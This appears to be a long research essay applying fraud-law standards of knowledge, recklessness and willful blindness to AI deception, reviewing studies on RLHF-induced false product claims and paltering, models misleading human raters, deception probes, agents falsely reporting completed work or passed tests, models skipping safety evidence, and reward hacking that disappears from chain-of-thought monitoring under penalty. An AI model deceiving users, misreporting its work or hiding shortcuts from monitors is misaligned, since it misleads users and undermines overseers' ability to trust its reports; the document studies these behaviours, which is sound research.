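The Negative condition resembles knowing falsity. The assistant's input showed that the feature was missing, yet Llama-3-8b usually claimed the opposite after training. The Unknown condition is closer to recklessness. The assistant had no basis for saying that the product had the feature, but a shopper would naturally assume that a shop's assistant had checked the product details. A person who gave that answer knowing they had no information would fall under section 526(c) of the *Restatement*.

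One published example shows how this can happen without an outright false statement. A shopper asked which of three televisions had an OLED display, and the list did not give the panel type for two of them. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b reported that the information was missing. After RLHF, it described both as potentially offering deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which a shopper would take as a sign of OLED.

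Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increased deception more when the truth was unknown. For Llama-3-8b, the increase in percentage points was larger in the Unknown condition (63.6 against 56.1), and their statistical test, which compares odds, supports this conclusion. But in relative terms, false claims in the Negative condition rose more (almost sixfold) than baseless claims in the Unknown condition (about fourfold). The data therefore do not clearly show that training promoted recklessness more than knowing falsity.

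The same trained tendency to say yes could have produced both the false claims and the baseless ones. A court would distinguish a speaker who contradicted a product list from one who had no list, but a developer might need to correct only one reward to fix both. After training, Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature most often when it was present and least often when it was absent, so the information had some influence. A completely indifferent speaker would have claimed the feature equally often whether it was present, absent or unknown.

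### An index of indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a number by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to its being true, and $y$ is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

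$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief behind the model's positive claims and $\mu_0$ is the average behind its negative ones. The standard deviation of the beliefs is $\sigma_p$, the proportion of claims that are positive is $q$, and the correlation between beliefs and claims is $r$.

Suppose an assistant considers four products and assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to their having a feature. The standard deviation is about 0.354. If the assistant claims the feature for the first two only, the average beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15. Half the claims are positive, so the square root is 0.5, and

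$$r = \frac{0.85 - 0.15}{0.354} \times 0.5 \approx 0.99$$

The index is therefore about 0.01. If the assistant instead claims the feature for the first and last products, both averages are 0.5 and the correlation is zero. The index is then 1, meaning that the assistant's claims have no connection with its beliefs.

If it claims the feature for the last two products only, every claim contradicts its belief. The correlation is then about −0.99, but the index is again 0.01. A consistent liar gets the same low score as an honest speaker because the claims of both depend closely on what they believe. Only the sign of the correlation distinguishes them.

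The index describes a set of statements and cannot classify any single one. An assistant that claimed the feature for the first three products would score about 0.35, which might reflect one lie among honest answers or mild carelessness throughout. The formula also fails if the assistant always says yes, because there are no negative claims to compare. Training for approval pushes a model toward always saying yes.

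In the marketplace experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues found that training weakened the link between the models' beliefs and claims much more than it worsened the beliefs themselves. They describe a trained model as less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it". This result is the most useful for comparison with fraud law because it distinguishes a mistaken speaker from one whose beliefs have little effect on what it says.

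The result depends on a crude measure of belief. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the matter and recorded the probability of the first token (word or part of a word) in its answer. Some models are sensitive to the order of the options, so the researchers who ran the game experiment varied it. The marketplace models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and a reward for immediate satisfaction is a particularly strong incentive to say yes. The assistant could answer only from the information it had, so the experiment did not test whether models seek evidence when they can.

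Philosophers disagree about whether a model can be indifferent to truth. Liang and colleagues treat models as agents with beliefs and aims in an "effective" sense. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that models have no beliefs and that the indifference lies in the training reward, which depends on user satisfaction and not on truth. That claim about the reward is too strong as a general account of RLHF. In Wen and colleagues' programming study, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, so a correct program was more likely to be approved. A reward based on such verdicts favors truth to the extent that raters notice errors.

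Counting only false claims also misses harm from paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Liang and colleagues looked for paltering and other misleading styles, and estimated how much each reduced the value that shoppers got from their purchases. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did similar damage. After RLHF, paltering was the most harmful style. Its estimated damage nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the damage from unverified claims hardly changed. Fraud law can reach some of these cases, because the Massachusetts instruction counts a misleading half-truth as a false statement. However, the labels for these styles are less certain than the claims about product features, since people who judged the same responses agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

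### Effects on human raters

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured whether training language models made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The raters earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for errors.

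The main measure was the false positive rate, the proportion of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

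Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

The researchers also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was actually correct. Those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so its rates do not describe current systems. It is still good evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading outputs without anyone asking for them. That would matter under an objective standard such as the FTC's, but the experiment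 does not show what the models treated as true.

### Searching for traces of deception

The training examples for Wen and colleagues' probe help to explain why it failed on models that had become misleading through RLHF. The original version was trained on a model's internal activity during two short exchanges, in which an assistant answered yes or no when asked whether it was helpful. That was enough to detect a planted habit, which may leave a distinct trace because researchers created it separately from the model's ordinary behaviour. Making the probe more powerful and trying many settings did not make it work on habits that arose from RLHF.

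More recent results for probes are more promising. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. But it targets statements the model believes to be false, so a probe could succeed at that and still miss a misleading habit that involves no such belief.

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) looked for signs of concealment in models' ordinary writing, which may be all an outside auditor can see. They retrained some models to pretend not to know about a topic, such as athletes or wars, and simply instructed others to do so. They then asked the models for short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to distinguish the concealing models' stories from those of honest models.

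Retraining was easy to detect. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time, even for models and topics it had not seen, probably because retraining had made the writing less fluent and more repetitive. Concealment by instruction was much harder to detect. With models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right at most 73% of the time, even when it had been trained on the same model's stories. With Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label and did no better than chance. Ten computer science graduate students who tried to identify a small model concealing by instruction were right 64% of the time but rarely agreed about individual stories.

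This was a hard test, like judging whether a witness has a secret from how they describe a holiday. The stories were not lies, so the failure to detect concealment in them does not show that individual lies by large models are undetectable. Ashok and colleagues also studied only written output, and a model's internal activity may contain more information. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's manner as evidence of honesty, particularly since concealment was harder to detect in larger models.

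### Guessing and unspoken knowledge in current models

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess when they do not know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the accuracy of its factual knowledge, so a model can know a great deal and still guess often.

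Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions and reports accuracy separately, which is important because a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. The firm's *All evaluations* lists the very small MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

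A high rate may indicate recklessness, since a speaker who does not know should say so, but the measure treats every wrong answer as a guess. A model that sincerely reports a false date it has learned has made an honest mistake, and its belief would protect it under *Derry*. The test cannot distinguish that model from one that invents a date. Asking each question in several forms, as MASK does, would help. A wrong answer that stays the same is more likely to reflect a mistaken belief than one that keeps changing, which suggests that the model had no belief to report.

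The firm's overall ranking also gives developers some reason to tolerate guessing. Accuracy makes up 10% of the total score and restraint makes up 5%. A lucky guess improves accuracy, so a developer may gain from letting the model guess.

A model can also mislead users by stating uncertain answers as if they were certain. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. A person who knew they were only 70% sure and spoke as if certain would fall under section 526(b). Testing for this requires comparing the model's wording with its internal probabilities, because expressing doubt would not change the number of correct answers.

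*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models false claims in several languages. In some cases the user asked the model to verify the claim, and in others only asked for information. Models that could identify a falsehood when asked to check it often did not challenge it when the user only asked for information. When they did object, they tended to mix corrections with agreement, which made the objection easy to miss. The gap between the two kinds of request was smaller for Qwen 3.5 models than for the others.

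This gap comes close to measuring recklessness in Duff's sense, because it separates a model that cannot recognise a falsehood from one that can but does not challenge it. It does not show why the model stays silent. Models challenged a claim less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend, so some of their silence may be deference to a usually reliable source, which is a better excuse than indifference.

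## Experiments and formal measures of avoided knowledge

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers either gave the model the relevant information or withheld it. Neither design can reveal willful blindness, in which someone suspects a fact, could check it and chooses not to. Some lawyers add that the person must want to be able to deny knowledge later. To test for willful blindness, researchers have to put evidence within the model's reach and record whether the model looks at it.

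### Choosing whether to look

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) uses a benchmark called SAFE. The model plays a professional, such as the clinical director responsible for an emergency triage system, who has to decide whether to launch an AI system. It can inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and a halted or cancelled launch earns nothing. A model that inspects the evidence learns of a problem, which may be trivial, and then decides whether to halt, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix.

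The prompt gives a 10%, 40% or 70% chance that the evidence contains an issue, and describes how serious such issues have been in similar projects. They range from a documentation inconsistency that affects nobody to a bias that raises the error rate for a protected group by 34%. The model loses 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for looking at the evidence. In a fifth condition, asking for the evidence may instead trigger a mandatory review and the cancellation of the project. Combining these conditions with five professional fields and three ways of presenting the evidence gives 900 scenarios. Four models each went through every scenario five times.

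When a named report was directly available, o3 inspected it in 48.3% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 68.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 96.3%. The severity of past issues made the largest difference. For example, o3's inspection rate was 15% when past issues had been negligible and 89% when they had been serious. Raising the stated chance of an issue from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

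In some cases, the models probably skipped the report simply because looking wasn't worth the points. Suppose that any issue in the report would make the launch fail. Finding it in time would then save 150 points, so the expected benefit of looking is 150 points times the probability of an issue. At 10%, that is 15 points, and a model should not give up 30 to look. At 70%, it is 105 points, and looking is worthwhile even if it takes 60. The prompts do not state that an issue would cause failure, so a model could reasonably use lower values. But on almost any version of this calculation, the probability should strongly affect the decision to look, and the models reacted to it only mildly.

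People who are willfully blind avoid a fact because they suspect it, so they should look less often as their suspicion grows. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet looked more often as the stated probability rose, and Opus looked nearly every time regardless of the probability. Only o3 showed a hint of a decline, inspecting slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, though still more often than at 10%.

### Cost, duty and the threat to the launch

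People sometimes avoid information even when it is free. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had participants choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one version, participants did not know whether the option that paid them more would leave the stranger worse off. They could find out at no cost, but many chose not to and took the larger payment. Tafveez describes such participants as using uncertainty to excuse selfishness while appearing fair, and cites later research in which ignorance also protects people's self-image.

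If models behaved similarly, they would avoid free evidence when finding a problem would oblige them to act on it. Tafveez tested this on 50 scenarios, changing only the price of looking (free or 60 points) and the consequences of finding a problem. The model had no duty to act on a problem, a duty to address it before launch, or the same duty with a warning that this might delay or cancel the project. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model looked under three of the six combinations.

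| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Free, duty that may delay or cancel the project | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 points, no duty | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |

Every model looked less often when looking carried a penalty, but the duty alone had a much smaller effect. With no penalty for looking and a prompt that imposed the duty without mentioning delay or cancellation, o3 still looked in 86% of runs and Sonnet in 96%. Most of o3's drop to 40% therefore came from the threat to the launch, which put the 100 points at risk.

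These results are evidence against a wish to avoid responsibility, because a model with that motive should have reacted to the duty itself. When models lost 60 points for looking, the duty made two of them look more often, raising GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 72% to 92%. Tafveez suggests that language about duties may make inspection seem like part of the procedure. The fifth condition of the main experiment fits that suggestion. When asking for the report could trigger a review, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet inspected almost every time, though the review would have given someone who preferred not to know another reason not to look.

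Tafveez also changed one detail in individual cases where a model had skipped inspection. Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91% to 100% of the selected cases. Removing the duty changed none of GPT-5.5's 23 decisions, 8% of Sonnet's 25 and 64% of o3's 25. Opus had no eligible cases. Because Tafveez selected cases where a change was likely to matter, these percentages show what can affect a decision, not how often it does.

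o3's behaviour looks more like willful blindness than Tafveez's interpretation allows. Tafveez treats o3's reaction to possible cancellation as concern for the payoff, which weakens the case for strategic ignorance. But the evidence was free, and looking endangered the launch only if it revealed a problem. By not looking, o3 avoided that risk. A courier who leaves a package shut because seeing drugs would cost him the job behaves in much the same way, and *Global-Tech* does not require that he also plan a denial. The case for suspicion is weaker, because the 40% figure is a single rate for all 50 scenarios and does not show how probable a problem was when o3 chose not to look.

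The models in SAFE also had nothing to gain from deniability. A failed launch lost the model 150 points whether or not it had looked, and nobody in the scenario would ask what it had known. Participants in the human experiment, by contrast, could feel or appear fairer by staying ignorant. A more direct test would penalize failure more heavily when the model had seen a warning, and check whether models skipped looking more often.

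A SAFE prompt tells the model how likely a problem is and offers a way to check, which the model can use or decline. The experiment shows that models sometimes decline the check despite the stated risk, but it leaves much of the legal test for willful blindness unresolved. In most cases, the models appear to decline because of the check's cost. A person who skips a check because it costs too much has failed to investigate, which may be reckless if the risk was serious, but has not taken a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth.

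### The models' explanations

Each model also wrote a few sentences to explain each choice, and a separate model sorted the explanations into categories. None of the explanations for skipping fell under strategic ignorance, the category for treating not knowing as useful because learning the facts would bring obligations or delay. At least 99% of them compared costs and benefits. Two people also sorted a sample of explanations for inspecting and skipping, and they agreed with the sorting model more than 92% of the time.

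The empty category is weak evidence that no such motive existed, because a person who avoids a fact in order to deny knowing it has good reason not to write that down. The prompts were also full of points and percentages, which made a cost–benefit explanation the easiest to give.

The explanations often failed to match what changed the decisions. When Tafveez raised the stated probability, Sonnet mentioned the change in over 90% of its new explanations but reversed its decision in only 30% of cases. When Tafveez replaced a vague offer of background records with a mention of a possible report, between 48% and 80% of the selected decisions changed, depending on the model, but the models acknowledged this change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. The comparisons of cost and duty are more reliable than the explanations because they depend on what the models did.

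### Ignorance without suspicion

Models in SAFE are told that evidence is available, but an agent doing ordinary work may not be. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks where carrying out the request would cause harm. The information revealing the harm was sometimes in an email that the task did not require the agent to open. Agents opened it in none of the runs in one setting and in 6% in the other, and they went ahead with the harmful action in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs respectively. In eight of the nine runs where the agent opened the email, it stopped.

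Those eight runs suggest that ignorance made a difference, although agents that open an extra email may be more cautious to begin with. Even when the fact appeared in a record that every run reached, agents caused the harm in 62.7% and 39.2% of runs. The experiment also doesn't suggest that agents avoided the email because of what it might contain. When the user had already stated the harm, agents still opened the relevant page, which a willfully blind person would have avoided, and stopped only after it confirmed what they had been told.

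An agent can also skip a check and then claim to have made it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled a flight booking without taking the required page snapshot. It said it could see the reservation details, added two flights to a real calendar, and told the user that the booking was complete. The claim to have seen the page had no basis, so it resembles a false statement about grounds under section 526(c). But nothing in the record suggests that the agent expected the snapshot to show a problem.

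Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, use logic to separate ignorance that can fully excuse an action from ignorance that cannot. They follow the philosopher Rik Peels, who gives the example of a father whose daughter eats a piece of poisoned chocolate. If he had no reason to suspect poison, he is blameless. If he had heard that somebody was poisoning chocolate nearby, and noticed that the bar was open, he is partly to blame for giving it to her. In the logic, a person is excusably ignorant of a fact $\varphi$ in the actual situation $w$ when

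$$\varphi \text{ is true at } w, \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is not true at any other situation the person considers possible.}$$

The second condition covers both a person who believes that $\varphi$ is false and one who has never thought about it. If the person has never thought about $\varphi$, the logic assigns it a third value, neither true nor false. A warning can remove the excuse by making the person consider a situation in which $\varphi$ is true.

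This account concerns moral blame, not legal liability, but it distinguishes the two experiments well. The probability in a SAFE prompt works like the news about the poisoner, so a model that skips cannot be excused on the ground that it never considered the problem. An agent that never thought about the extra email might have that excuse. Duff would be less forgiving, since failing to think of the email might itself show indifference. Researchers could test his explanation by including in the same email something the agent needs for its own task. An agent that then found and opened the email would have been able to look all along.

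Models can also disregard information they already have. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how models treat reports from people described in different ways. When the prompt did not describe the person, models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions. Where the gap was widest, they declined to assess 46% of reports from a person described as Black and 9% from a person described as white. The study compares this with people who avoid mentioning race even when it is plainly visible. Of these examples, this comes closest to a trained aversion to a subject. However, it differs from willful blindness, which means refusing to acquire information, because the models already had the information they refused to use.

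### A penalty on written reasoning

Researchers often look for evidence of a model's knowledge in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, but training can make that evidence disappear. A section of Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The report concerns reward hacking, getting a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

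During the run, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The first figure looks like a large improvement, so it could easily mislead someone who monitored only the reasoning. The model used far fewer of the telltale words, but hacking became more common. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in signs of hacking. The number it took without mentioning them would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

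In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The silent shortcuts may have involved the same internal recognition as before, or training may have turned some of them into habits without it. The figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but they do show that a clean chain of thought is poor evidence of honest belief if training has put pressure on it. Cheng adds that models differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at it. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

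The developer's own training removed the evidence in this case, so the model's silence does not show that it was trying to hide anything. A missing document in a human case, by contrast, may suggest that the defendant destroyed it.

### A score for access to a fact

Companies also fail to look, and they often have good search tools. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how cheaply and reliably it can establish a fact. The idea comes from a theory in philosophy that tools such as notebooks can form part of a person's mind. Perrier applies it to a company's databases, search systems and language models. A check receives the score

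$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $T$ is the expected cost of the check, $\tau$ is a reference cost that depends on the context, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Suppose a search of a company's logs takes six seconds and gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the reference time is ten minutes, $T/\tau$ is 0.01 and the score is about $0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.97$. A search just as accurate that took ten minutes would score 0.49. The company's score for a fact is the highest among its available checks, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

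The error rate can combine errors from several steps. A system might retrieve documents, have a language model summarise them, and verify the summary. If each step fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole process fails about 14% of the time. Perrier also wants companies to allow for uncertainty in their tests. With 1,000 test cases and a measured error rate of 2%, one standard formula gives an upper limit of about 5.9% at 95% confidence. Using that limit for the six-second search lowers its score from 0.97 to about 0.93.

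Perrier maps the score to four legal standards, each of which also needs evidence about what the company did or knew.

| Standard | What the score has to show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | A check meets a high threshold, even after allowing for uncertainty | The company ran it |
| Constructive knowledge | The best available check meets a threshold of reasonableness | The company could have run it but did not |
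| Willful blindness | A check was cheap, nearly free of errors, or both | The company was aware of a high probability and deliberately avoided the check |
| Recklessness | The check the company relied on was seriously unreliable | The company had clear evidence of this, or had never tested the check |

The main difficulty is that easy access to information doesn't prove that anyone suspected it existed or chose to avoid it. Two companies could have the same search tool and the same incriminating document. An executive at one has heard about the document and forbids anyone to search for it, while nobody at the other suspects it exists. Both companies would score 0.97, but only the first could be willfully blind.

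Perrier accepts that willful blindness needs evidence of deliberate avoidance, and his example includes it. A regulator warns a financial firm that certain transactions may be attempts to evade sanctions. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team not to run any new searches until the next audit. The warning and the manager's instruction are evidence that the firm suspected evasion and chose not to check. A high score adds only that the search would have been easy. This rules out one innocent explanation for skipping it, but a court would learn much more from the manager's instruction.

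Elsewhere Perrier goes further and describes a decision not to run an easy query as a "deliberate epistemic choice". This is true if somebody considered the query and rejected it. But a company with a good search system can easily establish millions of facts, most of which its staff will never think of. Under the constructive knowledge standard, better software could therefore make the company responsible for more facts that nobody suspected. A company might respond by keeping its search tools poor, although Perrier would treat a serious lack of capacity as evidence of negligence.

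The formula also has no term for what a check found. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable monitoring system discovers that a medical device fails twice as often as its safety limit allows. He describes the score as low because the claim that the device is safe turned out to be false. But his formula should give a high score, because the check was fast and accurate. It measures only how well the company could find out whether the device was safe.

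The score also depends on what counts as available. Perrier suggests that a bank could have constructive knowledge of money laundering because it had the data and staff to build a better detection system and did not. Building one would take far longer than running a query. If the score ignores that time, it assumes the bank could have learned things faster than any real company could.

The measure is more helpful for the divided coding agents described earlier. The first agent could easily and reliably pass the test log to the second, so the two together would score highly even though the second never saw the failure. A developer could use that gap to find where information gets lost.

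### Developers who decline to test

The same distinction applies to developers who choose not to test their models. Perrier gives the example of a technology company that uses AI to screen job applications. Published research shows that such models often favour one gender, and a simple audit would reveal whether this one does, but the company never runs it. Perrier considers this constructive knowledge. To prove willful blindness, a claimant would need evidence that somebody at the company thought this model was very probably biased and prevented the audit for that reason. General research about similar models might help show this, but would rarely be enough.

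A developer's own records are the most likely source of evidence that it avoided learning about a risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using training data and risk logs as evidence of what a developer could foresee, and a system's safety features as evidence of care. Good records could also help a developer defend itself. But a log that lists a specific risk the developer never tested for may be the evidence a claimant needs, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against keeping the log. Courts could reduce that incentive by counting it against a developer when records that a careful developer would normally keep are missing.

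Cost is the most natural innocent explanation for a missing test, as it was for most of the skips in SAFE. A court cannot rerun a developer's decision with the price removed, but it can look at how the developer handled similar tests. If a company routinely pays for tests that cost $10,000 each and cancels only the one on a behaviour that an engineer has just reported, the price does not explain the decision very well. If the company had cancelled every test that month because it had run out of money, the missing result would be much weaker evidence of avoidance.

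A developer can also arrange for its tests to miss the problem, as Pentalpha did when it didn't tell its lawyer that it had copied a fryer. The developer might give outside evaluators an older version of a model after seeing the newer one deceive raters, or ask them to look only at the final answers. Perrier lists similar steps inside a company, such as filtering out alerts from a reliable compliance system or moving damaging documents where searches won't reach them.

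Penalising a model's written reasoning could become a step of this kind. Google analysed its small run to estimate the effect of such pressure, and published the result. Another developer that had read the result, strongly suspected its own model of taking shortcuts, and applied the penalty to keep them out of its logs would find it much harder to claim that it did not know about them.

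## Each standard applied to one false claim by a model

The coding assistant's report that all the tests pass is false in all five versions, A to E, and the rater reads the same words in each. To tell the versions apart, a tester needs the assistant's records and, for some standards, a way to rerun the situation with one detail changed.

### Actual knowledge

Under this standard, the report is deceptive if the assistant treats the test as having failed at the moment it reports success. Version A may not meet this standard even though the log of the failure is in the assistant's input, because a model can easily miss one failure in a very long log. The mistake testers are most likely to make with this standard is counting everything in the input as known.

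A tester can copy the conversation up to just before the report and continue the copy with a neutral question, such as which tests failed. The tester asks the question several times in different words, then changes the failure in the log to a success and repeats the procedure. If the answers match the log both times, the assistant has registered the result.

Comparing the reports alone would not distinguish a liar from an assistant that ends every job with the same sentence, because both report success with either log. The tester can also change the assistant's incentives, for example by telling it that an honest report of failure will earn full marks. If the assistant then reports the failure, its earlier false report probably depended on the reward.

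The neutral question should be about the tests, not the assistant. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six developers to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but they did about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves (0.28). So a model that denies it would ever misreport a test is mostly giving a general view of AI assistants.

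### Willful blindness

Version C meets the willful blindness standard if the assistant treats a failure as highly probable, could easily check, and skips the check because of what it might show. The tester can measure how strongly the assistant suspects a failure by copying the conversation after the warning sign appears and asking the assistant in the copy how likely a failure is.

To find out why the assistant skipped the check, the tester can offer the log for free in runs with and without the warning sign. If the assistant opens the log in 95% of runs without the sign but only 40% of runs with it, it is avoiding the log when it has most reason to look. If it opens the log in 40% of runs either way, it is merely incurious. Offering the log for free also guards against the most likely mistake, which is to treat saving effort as avoiding knowledge. When finding a problem created no duty,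 all four models in the SAFE benchmark looked at free evidence every time, so a refusal under those conditions would deserve investigation.

A tester can put the log into the assistant's input and see whether it still reports success. If it does, its earlier ignorance made no difference, and it behaves like the assistant in version A. Nobody could run this test on Jewell to establish whether he would have left the car in Tijuana if he had seen the marijuana. In SAFE, Tafveez found that models that looked and discovered a problem serious enough to require a halt halted 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In that setting, at least, getting a model to look would usually have been enough to make it halt when it needed to.

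### Recklessness

A usable criterion for version B is that the assistant presents the tests as passed when it has no basis for saying so. The command log shows whether any test ran. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes comparing each agent's final message with its log to count claims that tests passed when none ran. Section 526(c) also requires the speaker to know that the basis is missing. To get closer to that standard, the tester can ask a copy of the assistant whether it ran the tests. If the copy wrongly answers yes, the assistant is confused about its own work and its case is closer to version D.

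*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) applied a similar check to twelve models reviewing collections of files. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

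Silence about incomplete work needs to be counted as well as express false claims. Grok-4.6 made an express false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in 54. The prompts asked agents to report how they scoped the review, so a reader would take silence to mean that nothing was missing.

Short tasks can produce more reassuring results. Most of the 14 combinations of model and software in *Low-Cost Assays* never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, but each had only 12 chances to do so. An agent that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 attempts.

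Under this standard, a tester may mistake a missing record for a missing check. For example, a helper agent may have run the tests in another session. Smyth and colleagues therefore added the helpers' file reads to the main record before scoring. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work.

The wording of the claim also matters. DeVilling gives the example of a model with no shipping data that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". DeVilling calls the answer fabricated. But the model may well have general information about typical shipping times, which is the basis it gives, and a customer who notices those words knows that it has not looked up the order.

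### Negligence

Version D is negligent if a competent developer with the same tools and information would have run a check that exposed the error. The tester can rerun the job with an instruction to confirm the test file's name, then record whether the error disappears and how long the check takes.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should hold models to the law's idea of reasonable behaviour, and points out that a reasonable person is not an average one. Texting at the wheel is unreasonable even though many drivers occasionally do it. Similarly, a coding assistant has no excuse for skipping a routine check just because most others do.

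Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create some missing database tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every database command because each began with a comment. The agent may have expected its fix to work, but a careful developer would have run it before promising a result.

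Hindsight is the main danger, because the check that would have caught an error looks obvious once someone has found the error. Testers can reduce this risk by writing down the routine checks before they see any failures. Smyth and colleagues similarly listed their planted defects, and the lines needed to spot each one, before running any agents.

### Effect on the rater

An objective test is met if a reasonable rater would form a false belief that matters to what they do next. Rane illustrates it with an American case from 1907. An employee named Embry told his company's president that he would quit unless he got a contract for the next year. The president replied, "go ahead, you're all right", and later said he had not meant to agree. The court held that Embry could reasonably take the words as a renewal, whatever the president had intended.

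To apply this test, the tester shows raters the report without the log and records how many accept the work. All five versions give the same result because the raters read the same sentence each time. The false belief also matters in practice. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false or unsupported claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The user had challenged the claim in each of these cases, so the averages leave out errors nobody noticed.

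The most likely mistake is to treat a bad effect as evidence that the assistant was dishonest or careless. In version E, the test tool was broken, so an honest, careful assistant would have written the same report.

### The verdicts and a count of 1,000 claims

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 false reports and sorts them into the five versions. Each standard in the table also covers the more blameworthy states of mind to its left.

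| Version | Claims | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness | Recklessness | Negligence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the log of the failure | 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: suspected a failure and declined to look | 60 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: never ran the tests | 380 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: ran the wrong test file | 240 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
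| E: the tool wrongly reported success | 200 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Share called deceptive | 1,000 | 12% | 18% | 56% | 80% | 100% |

Using different standards, a developer could honestly say that 12% of these false reports were deceptive, and a critic could honestly say that all of them were. Neither figure is very informative unless the person giving it states the standard.

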